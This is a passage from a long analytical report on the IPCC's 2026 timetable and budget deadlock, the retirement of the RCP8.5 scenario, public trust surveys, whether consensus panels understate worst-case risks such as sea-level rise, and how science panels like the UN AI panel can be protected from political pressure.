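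The Addis Ababa session, from 12 to 16 October 2026, was the last regular meeting at which governments could have chosen a timetable that fitted the stocktake. The IPCC's chair, the British energy researcher Jim Skea, set up a contact group only on the second day. The group produced seven options near the end of the week and cut them to four before time ran out, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for Third World Network, an organisation that follows the talks on behalf of developing countries. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that Skea suspended the session after it had overrun and many delegations from the poorest countries and island states had again had to leave. Skea called the outcome a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026)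 on the meeting.

The four options differ less than the quarrel over them suggests. All of them schedule the physical science report for April or May 2028, but they differ on the reports on the effects of climate change and on mitigation. The earliest option would finish the mitigation report in September 2028 and the latest in July 2029. But COP33 falls between those dates, and the two reports cover who suffers from climate change and what governments could do to limit it.

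### Who is politicising the calendar?

Dozens of countries, including small island states, the least developed countries and many rich countries, want all three reports before COP33. Vanuatu argued in Lima that delay would deprive countries of scientific information before major decisions, and the Netherlands said in Bangkok that late reports would be much less relevant to policy. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors had helped in the first stocktake by answering governments' arguments in person. He fears that other sources of "so-called science" will fill the gap if the panel's reports come late.

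India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal opponents of the timetable, and Basu (2026) adds China in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. They say governments and experts in poorer countries need longer to review drafts, especially when the review periods for different reports overlap. Researchers in these countries also find it harder to publish in academic journals, so an early cut-off date for new studies excludes more of their work. Patricia Nying'uro, who handles IPCC matters for the Kenyan government, has said the timetable doesn't give developing countries enough time to do research, publish it and contribute properly.

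Some critics go further and say that timing the reports to fit the stocktake itself politicises them. Bomzan describes a choice between an "unprecedented compressed timeline" and a reasonable pace that avoids "politicising" the science. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia called it "improper" to compress the cycle for an outside deadline, arguing that the IPCC has a broader purpose than supplying the stocktake. The objection has some merit. A panel that adjusts its schedule to a political event accepts that negotiators' needs should shape its work, and opponents can say that it is preparing material to help one side.

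But the slower timetable is no more neutral than the faster one, because releasing two reports after the conference will benefit the countries that face the most pressure from them. Under its rules, the IPCC must also coordinate its meetings with related international ones as far as possible, as Skea reminded governments in Lima. Its reports have always been meant for negotiators to use, and the release date can affect how useful they are without changing their findings.

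The claim that the schedule is rushed is partly right. Luxembourg argued that it was not rushed compared with the fifth cycle, but the earliest option would finish the mitigation report ten months sooner than that cycle did. It would be about as fast as the fourth cycle and much slower than the third. Bomzan counts less than three years between the selection of authors in August 2025 and the end of the technical part of the stocktake in June 2028. Even the earliest options would deliver the mitigation report after that technical stage, in time only for the final negotiations, which is a problem for both sides. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that this was "already kind of late" and that some governments would say they had no time to absorb the findings.

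Kari De Pryck, who has studied how governments approve IPCC texts, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some complaints about inclusion are legitimate. Both can be true, since a government can make a fair argument about poor countries' workload because it wants a delay for other reasons. One test of its sincerity is whether it supports measures that would help those countries without postponing the reports, such as money for reviewers or earlier access to drafts.

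The deadlock mainly threatens the panel's legitimacy and its usefulness for decisions. The governments that want later reports base their case on fairness and workload, not on errors in the findings. Skea told Carbon Brief that there had been a "loss of trust between different groups of countries", but that the deadlock had not so far delayed the science because authors had kept meeting and drafting.

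### The budget and the American withdrawal

By late 2026, the dispute over the timetable had led to a dispute over the budget. The IPCC had managed with yearly decisions because the competing timetables required the same work in the early years. They diverge during 2027, when one requires author meetings and reviews that another schedules for later. Some governments therefore objected to proposed budgets that seemed to favour a particular timetable, and the Addis Ababa meeting ended without a budget for 2027. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an approved budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has.

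Governments resumed the session online from 1 December. Early on 4 December they agreed on a partial budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until their next in-person meeting. In public Skea said he was encouraged by the constructive tone, according to Basu. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session reports that he also called the deal a "severe compromise" that kept the panel from a financial "precipice". The dispute is partly about whether poor countries have a fair say, but many of them again missed the decision. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet would make it hard to take part online, and Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, said that fewer than ten managed to.

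The withdrawal of the United States, long the panel's largest donor, added to the pressure on its finances. In February 2025 the country pulled out of the Hangzhou meeting days before it began, CarbonCopy reported. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering government agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations "as soon as possible". The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC among 35 organisations outside the United Nations, although two UN bodies founded the panel. It also orders withdrawal from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty underlying the Paris Agreement.

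The IPCC has no treaty of its own for a country to leave, and any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may belong to it. US withdrawal therefore means that American officials stop attending and the government stops paying, and a later president could reverse both. American scientists can still work on the reports because observer organisations can nominate authors, and a group of US universities has organised such nominations. But Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that the panel's budget was under significant pressure after the withdrawal.

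The deadlock began in Istanbul, a year before Trump returned to office, and other governments led the opposition, so the United States did not cause it. Its withdrawal does weaken the panel, because if the United States is still absent when governments approve the seventh reports, American officials will be able to dismiss the findings without contradicting their own delegation.

### A scenario retired

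Trump has also attacked the panel's reputation. In late November 2026, after a UN climate conference failed, he wrote on social media that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (Yandell 2026), a FactCheck.org article, found that this had not happened. Trump was probably distorting a change in the scenarios that climate modellers use. He had done the same in May, when he wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong.

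The scenario in question, RCP8.5, assumes very high emissions. Researchers published it in 2011 as the highest of four standard scenarios, which let modelling centres around the world run experiments on the same assumptions. It was at roughly the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available that assumed no climate policy, and it implied about 4.3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by the end of the century. In April 2026 an international group of researchers published seven new scenarios, the highest of which leads to about 3.3°C in 2100. They judged emissions as high as RCP8.5's to be implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly.

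McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that a project of the World Climate Research Programme designs the standard scenarios and the IPCC then assesses the studies that use them, so the IPCC neither wrote the old scenario nor retired it. Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University, who helped lead the work on both the old and new sets of scenarios, said the project treated the IPCC's comments like those of any other reviewer. Trump did not mention that the researchers dropped the most optimistic scenarios along with the worst ones, or that even their lowest scenario now peaks at about 1.7°C of warming, above the 1.5°C goal. Van Vuuren estimates that the world is on course for 2.5°C to 3°C.

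Critics of RCP8.5 fairly complained that some research papers had called it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing more about the climate. Van Vuuren says this was incorrect and that the scenario was always a low-probability, high-risk case. Other scientists had argued since at least 2017 that the fivefold growth in coal use it required by 2100 was not believable. Others defended the scenario, and emissions tracked it until about 2015, according to the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe in an earlier FactCheck.org article, *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*.

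The IPCC does not assign probabilities to its scenarios, which leaves it exposed to this kind of attack. Readers supply their own probabilities, and the most alarming scenario tends to attract the most attention. When researchers later drop that scenario, an opponent can present the change as an admission of error. A body that had published a probability for such high emissions could have lowered it each year as the growth of coal slowed. Dropping the scenario would then have been a smaller change, and harder to describe as a retraction.

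### What the surveys measure

None of this shows whether people believe the IPCC less than they used to. The best-known study of the 2009 emails, *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, compared national surveys of Americans from late 2008 and January 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from more than four-fifths to about three-quarters.

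Leiserowitz and colleagues also found that just under 30% of respondents had heard of the emails, and about half of those, or around 15% of the public, said the news had made them trust climate scientists less. The loss of trust was concentrated among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. Scientists remained the most trusted source on the subject, and by June 2010 the share who thought warming was happening had begun to recover, to 61%.

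The study gives reasonable evidence that the emails caused some loss of trust, but not that they caused the whole decline. People who already doubted climate science were more likely to follow the story and to say that it had changed their minds. Over the same 14 months, the economy fell into a deep recession, Barack Obama replaced Bush, and media coverage of climate change dropped, as the study points out. Polling by the Pew Research Center is stronger evidence of other causes, because the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, the month before the emails appeared.

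In 2014, William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith tested for a lasting effect by counting internet searches around the world. Searches for sceptical phrases jumped after the emails and again after the glacier error, but the two researchers found no effect that lasted more than a few months. This evidence is indirect because searches show interest rather than belief, but it is some of the only evidence on a mistake made by the IPCC itself.

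The American party gap is older and larger. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright analysed Gallup polls and found that in 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Belief rose in the country as a whole even as the parties moved apart, so the national average alone would have hidden the split.

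Surveys of trust also show the gap. In 2016 Pew found that 70% of liberal Democrats trusted climate scientists "a lot" to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. An estimate that most members of one party doubt is of limited use to a government that changes hands every few years.

The IPCC's conduct probably didn't cause this split, because a similar one has opened over science in general. Using the General Social Survey, the sociologist Gordon Gauchat found that the share of American conservatives with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell from nearly half in 1974 to about 35% in 2010, while confidence among liberals and moderates held steady. The decline began well before the IPCC existed. A sharper one came with the Covid-19 pandemic. Pew found that the share of Republicans with little or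 no confidence in scientists rose from 14% in April 2020 to 38% in October 2023. No IPCC scandal explains that change, but it would still appear in a survey that asks only about "scientists".

Evidence from outside the United States is more favourable. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. The United States scored 3.86, despite its party gap. People on the political right trusted scientists less in several Western countries, but in most countries the study found no such link. A companion study by Omid Ghasemi and colleagues found that, in most of the countries, people trusted climate scientists slightly less than scientists in general.

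The 68-country survey shows that there was no worldwide crisis of trust in 2022 and 2023, when researchers collected the data. It cannot show whether trust had been falling, because they asked the questions only once. It also cannot show the effects of the deadlock or the American withdrawal, because both began after the survey.

None of these surveys asked about the IPCC. No polling organisation seems to have followed trust in the panel over time, in the United States or worldwide, and there is no measurement of whether trust changed after the dispute over chapter 8, the replacement of Watson or the events of 2024 to 2026. Many people who trust or distrust climate scientists may never have heard of the panel. A direct survey would first have to establish whether respondents knew what the panel was, then ask separately whether they thought its reports were accurate and whether they thought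 governments had influenced them. It would need to repeat these questions after each report. Officials and ministers would need a separate survey, because they are the panel's main audience and no public poll measures what they believe.

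## Do consensus panels understate the worst outcomes?

Surveys can show whether people believe a panel, but not whether its estimates are right. For catastrophic risk, accuracy matters most in the tail, the improbable, extreme outcomes. Some critics say the IPCC plays down the worst climate outcomes because its authors have to agree on a text. Others say climate research exaggerates them by relying on an emissions scenario that few researchers now find plausible. Good evidence supports parts of both complaints.

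### How agreement trims the tail

Suppose a report's ten authors must describe the chance that the sea will rise by more than two metres this century. Eight put it at 1% and two put it at 20%. They can't agree to call the risk either serious or negligible, so the report describes the middle of the range, which all ten accept, and stays vague about the rest. It leaves out the average of their estimates, which is 4.8%, and a planner designing a sea wall may take the vagueness as reassurance.

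Nobody in this example is timid or dishonest. Agreement of this kind should also trim the optimistic end, making the range too narrow rather than too low. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that the error is one-sided. They proposed that scientists err "on the side of least drama", requiring more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They attributed this mainly to the value scientists place on restraint and objectivity, and thought it might affect groups writing an assessment more than individuals.

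Scientists also face harsher criticism for overstating a danger than for understating it. In February 1992 NASA researchers warned that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole formed, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack by environmentalists on scientists for being too cautious. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' own best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in the IPCC's report.

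Their main evidence comes from comparing projections with what happened. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models the 2007 report assessed. None of the IPCC's projections at that time included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

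The record is short, however, and mixed. The first IPCC report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier reviews they relied on covered few variables and partly used the same data. One of their examples has also weakened, because carbon dioxide emissions, which were then following the highest scenarios, have since grown more slowly.

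In 2019, RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, argued that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, rather than a fear of drama. Speaking more freely would address restraint, but if the problem is a reliance on models, scientists need a respectable way to put numbers on things that models can't yet handle. Sea level fits RealClimate's explanation at least as well as it fits a fear of drama.

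### What the sea-level estimates left out

Ice sheets lose ice by melting at the surface and by flowing into the sea. When the IPCC's authors prepared the 2007 report, they could calculate surface melting reasonably well, but parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than models had simulated. They assumed that ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate and did not try to forecast an acceleration, which produced a range of 0.18–0.59 m of sea-level rise by the 2090s. They could instead have used the models with a warning, published several rough estimates, or presented their range as a probable lower bound.

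The report's summary disclosed the omission, stating that larger values were possible and that scientists understood ice flow too poorly to give an upper bound. But the top of the published range was lower than the 0.88 m in the 2001 report, so readers who saw only the numbers would have thought the outlook had improved. Several authors told Brysse and colleagues that the report gave the best judgement possible with the information they had. That is a fair defence, because simpler methods of estimating ice loss were just emerging and had not yet passed peer review. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

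Later reports included faster ice flow and covered unlikely, extreme outcomes more fully. The ranges below use slightly different starting dates, so small differences between them mean little.

| Source | Conditions | Sea-level rise by about 2100 | Treatment of higher values |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | Six emissions scenarios | 0.18–0.59 m (90% of model results) | Possible, with no upper bound |
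| IPCC, 2013 | Very high emissions | 0.52–0.98 m ("likely") | Antarctic collapse could add up to several tenths of a metre |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | 5°C of warming | 0.79–1.74 m (middle two-thirds) | 5% chance of more than 2.38 m |
| IPCC, 2021 | Very high emissions | 0.63–1.01 m ("likely") | A rise approaching 2 m "cannot be ruled out" |

The 2021 report described the worst case as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", an account of how events could unfold. Floating ice shelves break up early, Antarctic ice retreats abruptly and Greenland melts faster than projected, which together could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. Including a storyline is much better than leaving out the worst case, but an engineer can't tell from it whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The full chapter did give some high-end figures, with low confidence, based partly on a study that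 had asked experts individually for probabilities.

### Asking experts one by one

That study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), used structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting, weighting and combining experts' probability judgements. The organisers held two-day workshops in early 2018, one with 13 ice-sheet specialists in Washington and one with nine near London. The experts discussed the questions as a group but answered them privately. For each quantity, they gave a low value that they thought had a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that they thought had a 5% chance of being too low.

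To decide how much weight each expert should get, the organisers also asked 16 "seed" questions about the field, whose true answers they could establish. About 10% of the true answers, or one or two of the 16, should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's stated ranges. The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. By the standard formula, an expert who missed six of the 16, with three answers above the stated ranges and three below, would score about 0.04. Anyone who missed seven would score below 0.01, the cutoff for getting any weight.

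The organisers multiplied this score by a measure of informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. Informativeness varied by only a factor of three among the experts, while accuracy scores varied by seven orders of magnitude, so accuracy largely determined the weights. Eight of the 22 experts passed the cutoff, six from Washington and two from London. The cutoff that gave the best combined score would have left only two experts, but the organisers used a looser one so that both workshops would be represented.

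For 5°C of warming by 2100, the experts' weighted estimates gave a middle value of 51 cm of sea-level rise from ice sheets alone, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. The IPCC's 2013 report had given a "likely" range of 6–35 cm for roughly comparable conditions. Adding the expansion of warmer seawater and other sources brought the total to between 0.62 and 2.38 m, with a 5% chance of falling above that range and a 5% chance of falling below it.

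A "likely" range can leave out up to a third of the probability, including outcomes far worse than its upper end. For 2200, with 5°C of warming, the experts gave a 17% chance that ice sheets would add more than 2.5 m to sea level and a 5% chance that they would add more than 7.5 m.

Bamber and colleagues also asked experts whether extreme losses would occur together. If three ice sheets each have a 5% chance of an extreme loss and behave independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If the extreme losses always occur together, the chance is 1 in 20. The experts' answers fell between these cases, and accounting for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. A panel that assessed war, famine and disease in separate chapters would face the same problem.

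The far tail is still the weakest part of the result. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that experts tend to be overconfident and are hard to calibrate on poorly understood processes that nobody has observed. Statisticians also have to choose a curve to fit the experts' few figures. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* found that this choice considerably affected projections of Antarctic ice loss, especially in the tails.

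The assumed temperature matters even more. The 5% chance of a rise above 2.38 m applies to a 5°C case that Bamber and colleagues called "roughly equivalent to business as usual", but the highest of the new standard scenarios reaches only about 3.3°C by 2100. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance the world faces. At 2°C, the experts' estimates imply a 5% chance of more than 1.26 m and a 1% chance of more than 1.63 m. The elicitation does show that the IPCC's earlier ranges left out much of what some experts thought possible.

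### How often do scientists study high warming?

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) extended the complaint from sea level to catastrophe in general, arguing that researchers have neglected whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or human extinction. It blamed the focus on the 1.5°C and 2°C targets, the habit of avoiding dramatic claims, the IPCC's consensus process and the difficulty of studying how one crisis sets off another. One review it cites found that only 9% of 2,143 papers on climate and health specifically discussed more extreme effects or wider risks such as famine and conflict.

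Kemp and colleagues called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of the panel's 14 special reports had covered. The panel has not commissioned one, but the outline that governments agreed for its next physical science report includes a chapter on abrupt changes and low-likelihood, high-impact events.

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared how often recent IPCC reports mentioned each level of warming with the probability of that warming if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million. Warming of 3°C or more had about a two-thirds chance but accounted for just over 10% of mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% chance but accounted for less than 1% of mentions. A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues), found that the first four assessments gave roughly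 equal attention to warming above and below 2°C, while only 14% of mentions in the sixth were above 2°C.

The counts are crude, as both papers acknowledge. The search picked up any mention of a temperature, so one of the three mentions of 8°C in a report on climate impacts was about salmon. The comparison also depends on the assumed concentration. If the special report on 1.5°C is left out, mentions and probabilities roughly match at 550 parts per million, the level the authors expected from existing policies and plans. The probabilities came from a 2015 book and describe how far temperatures would eventually rise, which can take centuries, whereas most IPCC projections stop at 2100. Critics also pointed out that newer research had found very high warming to be less likely than previously thought, and the authors conceded that the range had narrowed.

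Readers of the follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a more basic objection. The IPCC mentions 1.5°C and 2°C constantly because they are the Paris Agreement's targets, so counts of temperature mentions may reflect discussion of policy rather than research. One reader suggested checking how often the figures appeared near phrases such as "policy targets". Jehn called this a good idea and promised to look into it. Until someone does this check, the counts are weak evidence that scientists neglect high warming. The review of health papers is more direct evidence that they neglect catastrophe.

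### The case that research exaggerates

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied to Kemp and colleagues in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They counted mentions of emissions scenarios instead of temperatures in the IPCC's last two reports on climate impacts. About half were of RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that modellers have since dropped, or its successor. They considered both implausible, and thought a more realistic high case would bring 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100, with losses of roughly 2–15% of world output, while average incomes in most countries more than doubled. They also warned that fear of disaster can produce cruel policies, as it did when exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation encouraged forced sterilisation.

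In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered that studying a high-emissions scenario is different from assessing catastrophe. A study of crop yields under RCP8.5 may assume very high emissions but leave out what happens when several harvests fail and governments ban food exports. They added that temperatures could reach the same level with lower emissions if the climate responds more strongly than expected. These points answer the scenario count well, but they don't remove the bias in impact studies that treat RCP8.5 as the normal future.

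Their arithmetic is less convincing. They listed five layers of risk: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. They calculated that if each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. But the 99% is an assumption, and the calculation treats failure in any one layer as enough to cause catastrophe. If all five had to fail independently, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The true chance is presumably between the two, since a resilient society can absorb larger shocks than a fragile one, for which even a moderate shock can become a disaster.

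In *Why I Left Breakthrough to Work on Climate Prediction Markets*, the climate scientist Patrick Brown argues more broadly that social and professional incentives push academic research towards predictions of harm and away from the costs of restricting energy use. He says researchers choose questions and frame results to suit policies they already support, and calls the result "policy-based evidence". He also thinks models often leave out what is hardest to model, which can include people's ability to adapt. Brown now works for a company that runs prediction markets, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

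Brown had earlier offered his own work as an example. In September 2023, days after *Nature* published a paper he had led on warming and California wildfires, he wrote in The Free Press that he had left out important causes, such as forest management, because he thought this would improve the paper's chances of acceptance. *Nature*'s editor, Magdalena Skipper, replied that reviewers had asked about the missing factors and that Brown's team had argued against including them. The reviewers evidently hadn't demanded the narrow focus, and Brown's account suggests that researchers may supply what they believe editors want without being asked, but one case can't show how common this is.

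*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. The IPCC's Summaries for Policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the panel's own Technical Summaries, and newspapers leaned further. Both the summaries and the newspapers stayed within the IPCC's accepted scientific ranges. Most of the shift came from stressing the larger effects within a range, and almost none from choosing the worst emissions scenarios.

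Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, calls the finding by Galiani and colleagues the first evidence that the IPCC's process amplifies the science. The finding is evidence against the idea that government approval always waters down a summary. But Galiani and colleagues compared one IPCC document with another, so they could not detect a risk that both left out. For example, their comparison would not have identified the omission of faster ice flow from the 2007 projections as an understatement.

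### Can both charges be right?

The two complaints are compatible because they concern different probabilities that go into a prediction. The "least drama" hypothesis is mainly about the probability of a disaster in a given scenario, and the sea-level record supports it for processes that models couldn't represent. The criticism of RCP8.5 is about the probability of the scenario itself, and it is strongest for studies of climate impacts.

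These errors don't reliably cancel out. Suppose, as an invented example, that very high emissions are 5% likely and would bring a 10% chance of a two-metre rise. They then contribute 0.5% to the overall risk. A reader who thinks such emissions are 50% likely, but trusts a panel that puts the chance of such a rise under them at 2%, will calculate 1%. That is only twice the true figure, although one input is ten times too high and the other is five times too low. If modellers then correct only the emissions figure, the estimate falls to 0.1%, a fifth of the true risk.

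Brown's criticism and that of Kemp and colleagues can also both be true. A literature may contain too many papers predicting moderate harm and too few investigating collapse, because crop losses are easier to model and publish on than the ways famine leads to war. Neither side has measured the whole literature, so the size of each bias is unknown.

### What a panel could publish

A panel could let a minority of its authors dissent from its view of the worst outcomes and publish their own probability and reasons. This would give scientists an option that governments already have in IPCC meetings. Campaigners would quote the highest figure and their opponents the lowest, but both can already quote outlying papers, usually without knowing how many experts agree with them.

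Publishing every member's probability would show this. In the example of the ten authors, readers would see eight estimates of 1% and two of 20%, and could ask what the two know or fear that the others don't. Anonymity would make it less risky for members to give an alarming answer. Bamber and colleagues published the participants' names but identified their scores only by number. Beard and colleagues recommend that researchers on existential risk use structured elicitation more widely. A panel that uses it should publish both weighted and unweighted results, because a few accurate answers to seed questions can give two or three people most of the weight.

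A panel's table of estimates should also list what the estimates leave out. For each omission, the panel could state whether including it would raise or lower the estimated risk, and by roughly how much. The 2007 sea-level table could have noted that its 0.59 m figure excluded faster ice flow and given a rough range from individual experts beside it.

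## Can a panel be designed to withstand political pressure?

Whether a panel can publish minority estimates, or admit what its figures leave out, depends on who controls it. The newest test is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly founded in August 2025. Its 40 members review research on AI's opportunities and risks. They first met on 3 March 2026, elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Governments have much less control over the panel's text than over the IPCC's, and have committed themselves to much less.

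### Who appoints the members

Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities...* (2025), the Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 people, and the Assembly then appointed them. They serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. Governments could nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General only had to give their nominations "due consideration".

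Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that his side wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Rich countries opposed any such channel.

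The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states recorded no vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia, saying the expert helped run a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against that expert alone.

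Voting on a single list protects individual scientists because no government can block one expert it dislikes, as the Bush administration tried to do with the IPCC's chair in 2002. But it concentrates power in the Secretary-General. All 40 terms end on the same day in February 2029, and members who hope for a second term will have a reason to please whoever draws up the next list. Longer, staggered terms with no reappointment would remove most of that incentive.

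The loss of commitment is already visible in the United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, according to the panel. The US government has publicly opposed the panel, so it can dismiss the findings without contradicting itself.

### Who approves the text

Governments have no formal power to alter the AI panel's reports. The resolution contains no approval step, and the UN's FAQ states that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. They held the first session on 19 June, 12 days before publication, and spoke of the report as already written.

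A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that it was unclear whether states could filter the panel's work as they do the IPCC's summaries. The FAQ answers the question about formal approval, but a statement on a website is weaker than a rule that governments have adopted, and it doesn't cover informal pressure. At the June session (*Informal meeting of the plenary...*, 2026), Ressa said that members had felt pulled by both governments and an industry-funded field but had "held the line".

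Governments had also limited the panel's content in advance. The resolution restricts the panel to non-military AI and requires it to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio defended the second limit at a UN press briefing on 1 July, saying that if the panel made policy recommendations, its work would become "very politicized". Excluding military AI is harder to defend in a body that assesses catastrophic risk. AI could kill a large share of humanity by helping to start or fight a war, and the panel cannot assess that risk.

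The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, falls between this arrangement and the IPCC's. Britain commissioned it, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, organised the first edition, published in January 2025. Governments back the report and their nominees comment on drafts, but governments do not approve it line by line. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) describes a February 2026 session where Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the institute's director discussed the latest edition with Bengio. The authors therefore have an official audience, but no delegation has a veto. The drawback is that a minister can praise the report in public and ignore it afterwards, because nobody from the ministry has agreed to its wording.

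### How large a majority?

Governments can approve a panel's report without reaching consensus. In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the AI panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from the University of Oxford, suggested a compromise. Between 15 and 20 experts would write the annual report. A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, could then amend it, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. Any council member that disagreed with a passage could add a dissenting footnote.

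Removing a finding would take two-thirds of 40 votes, or 27, so a single government could no longer do it alone. At the IPCC's 2014 meeting in Berlin, where 107 governments were present, the rule would have required 72 votes to delete the figures that grouped countries by income. Ten governments reportedly signed the formal reservation about those figures, so they would have needed another 62 votes. They might have found them, but they would have had to ask openly. The footnote also helps, because it shows readers which government objected and leaves the finding in place.

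The Oxford rule is weaker than consensus in one respect, because 27 governments could overrule the experts, whereas IPCC authors can usually block a change they consider false. Oweke's old bloc has 134 of the UN's 193 members and would hold about 28 seats on a council with the same proportions. The real number could differ, since Morse and colleagues would reserve some seats for each region and encourage the election of leading AI countries, and a bloc that large rarely votes together. Still, the rule protects experts from isolated governments better than from large coalitions. The council would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the final report, so 14 states could threaten to reject all of it to win changes to a few lines. Publishing the experts' draft alongside the approved version would at least show what the bargaining had changed.

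A proposed Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks would cover nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, asteroids and other dangers that could destroy civilisation, so that governments could compare them on the same terms. Its reports would recommend policies and describe disagreement and improbable outcomes, and would not have to seek consensus. Each country would have one delegate, and 90% of the delegates would have to endorse every line of a report's summary for policymakers.

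If all 193 UN members voted, 20 of them could block a line. They could also block a whole subject, because the working groups would need 90% support to start a report. The nine nuclear-armed states would need only 11 partners to prevent an assessment of nuclear war, and they could probably find them among their allies. The 90% rule protects the panel from one obstructive government but does little against a small alliance with a shared interest in preventing an assessment.

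| Body | Who can change the text | What it takes to block a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary | Governments and authors together | One determined government |
| UN AI panel | Its 40 members | Governments cannot |
| International AI Safety Report | Its authors, after comments | Governments cannot |
| Oxford proposal | 27 of 40 council states, or the experts while drafting | 27 states |
| Proposed catastrophic risk panel | Its authors, after comments | 20 of 193 states |

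### Who pays and who runs the office

Governments gave the AI panel no budget of its own. In the resolution, they told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, and these contributions must be public. Tucker and colleagues found four funders named in the preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The report did not include the amount or conditions of each contribution.

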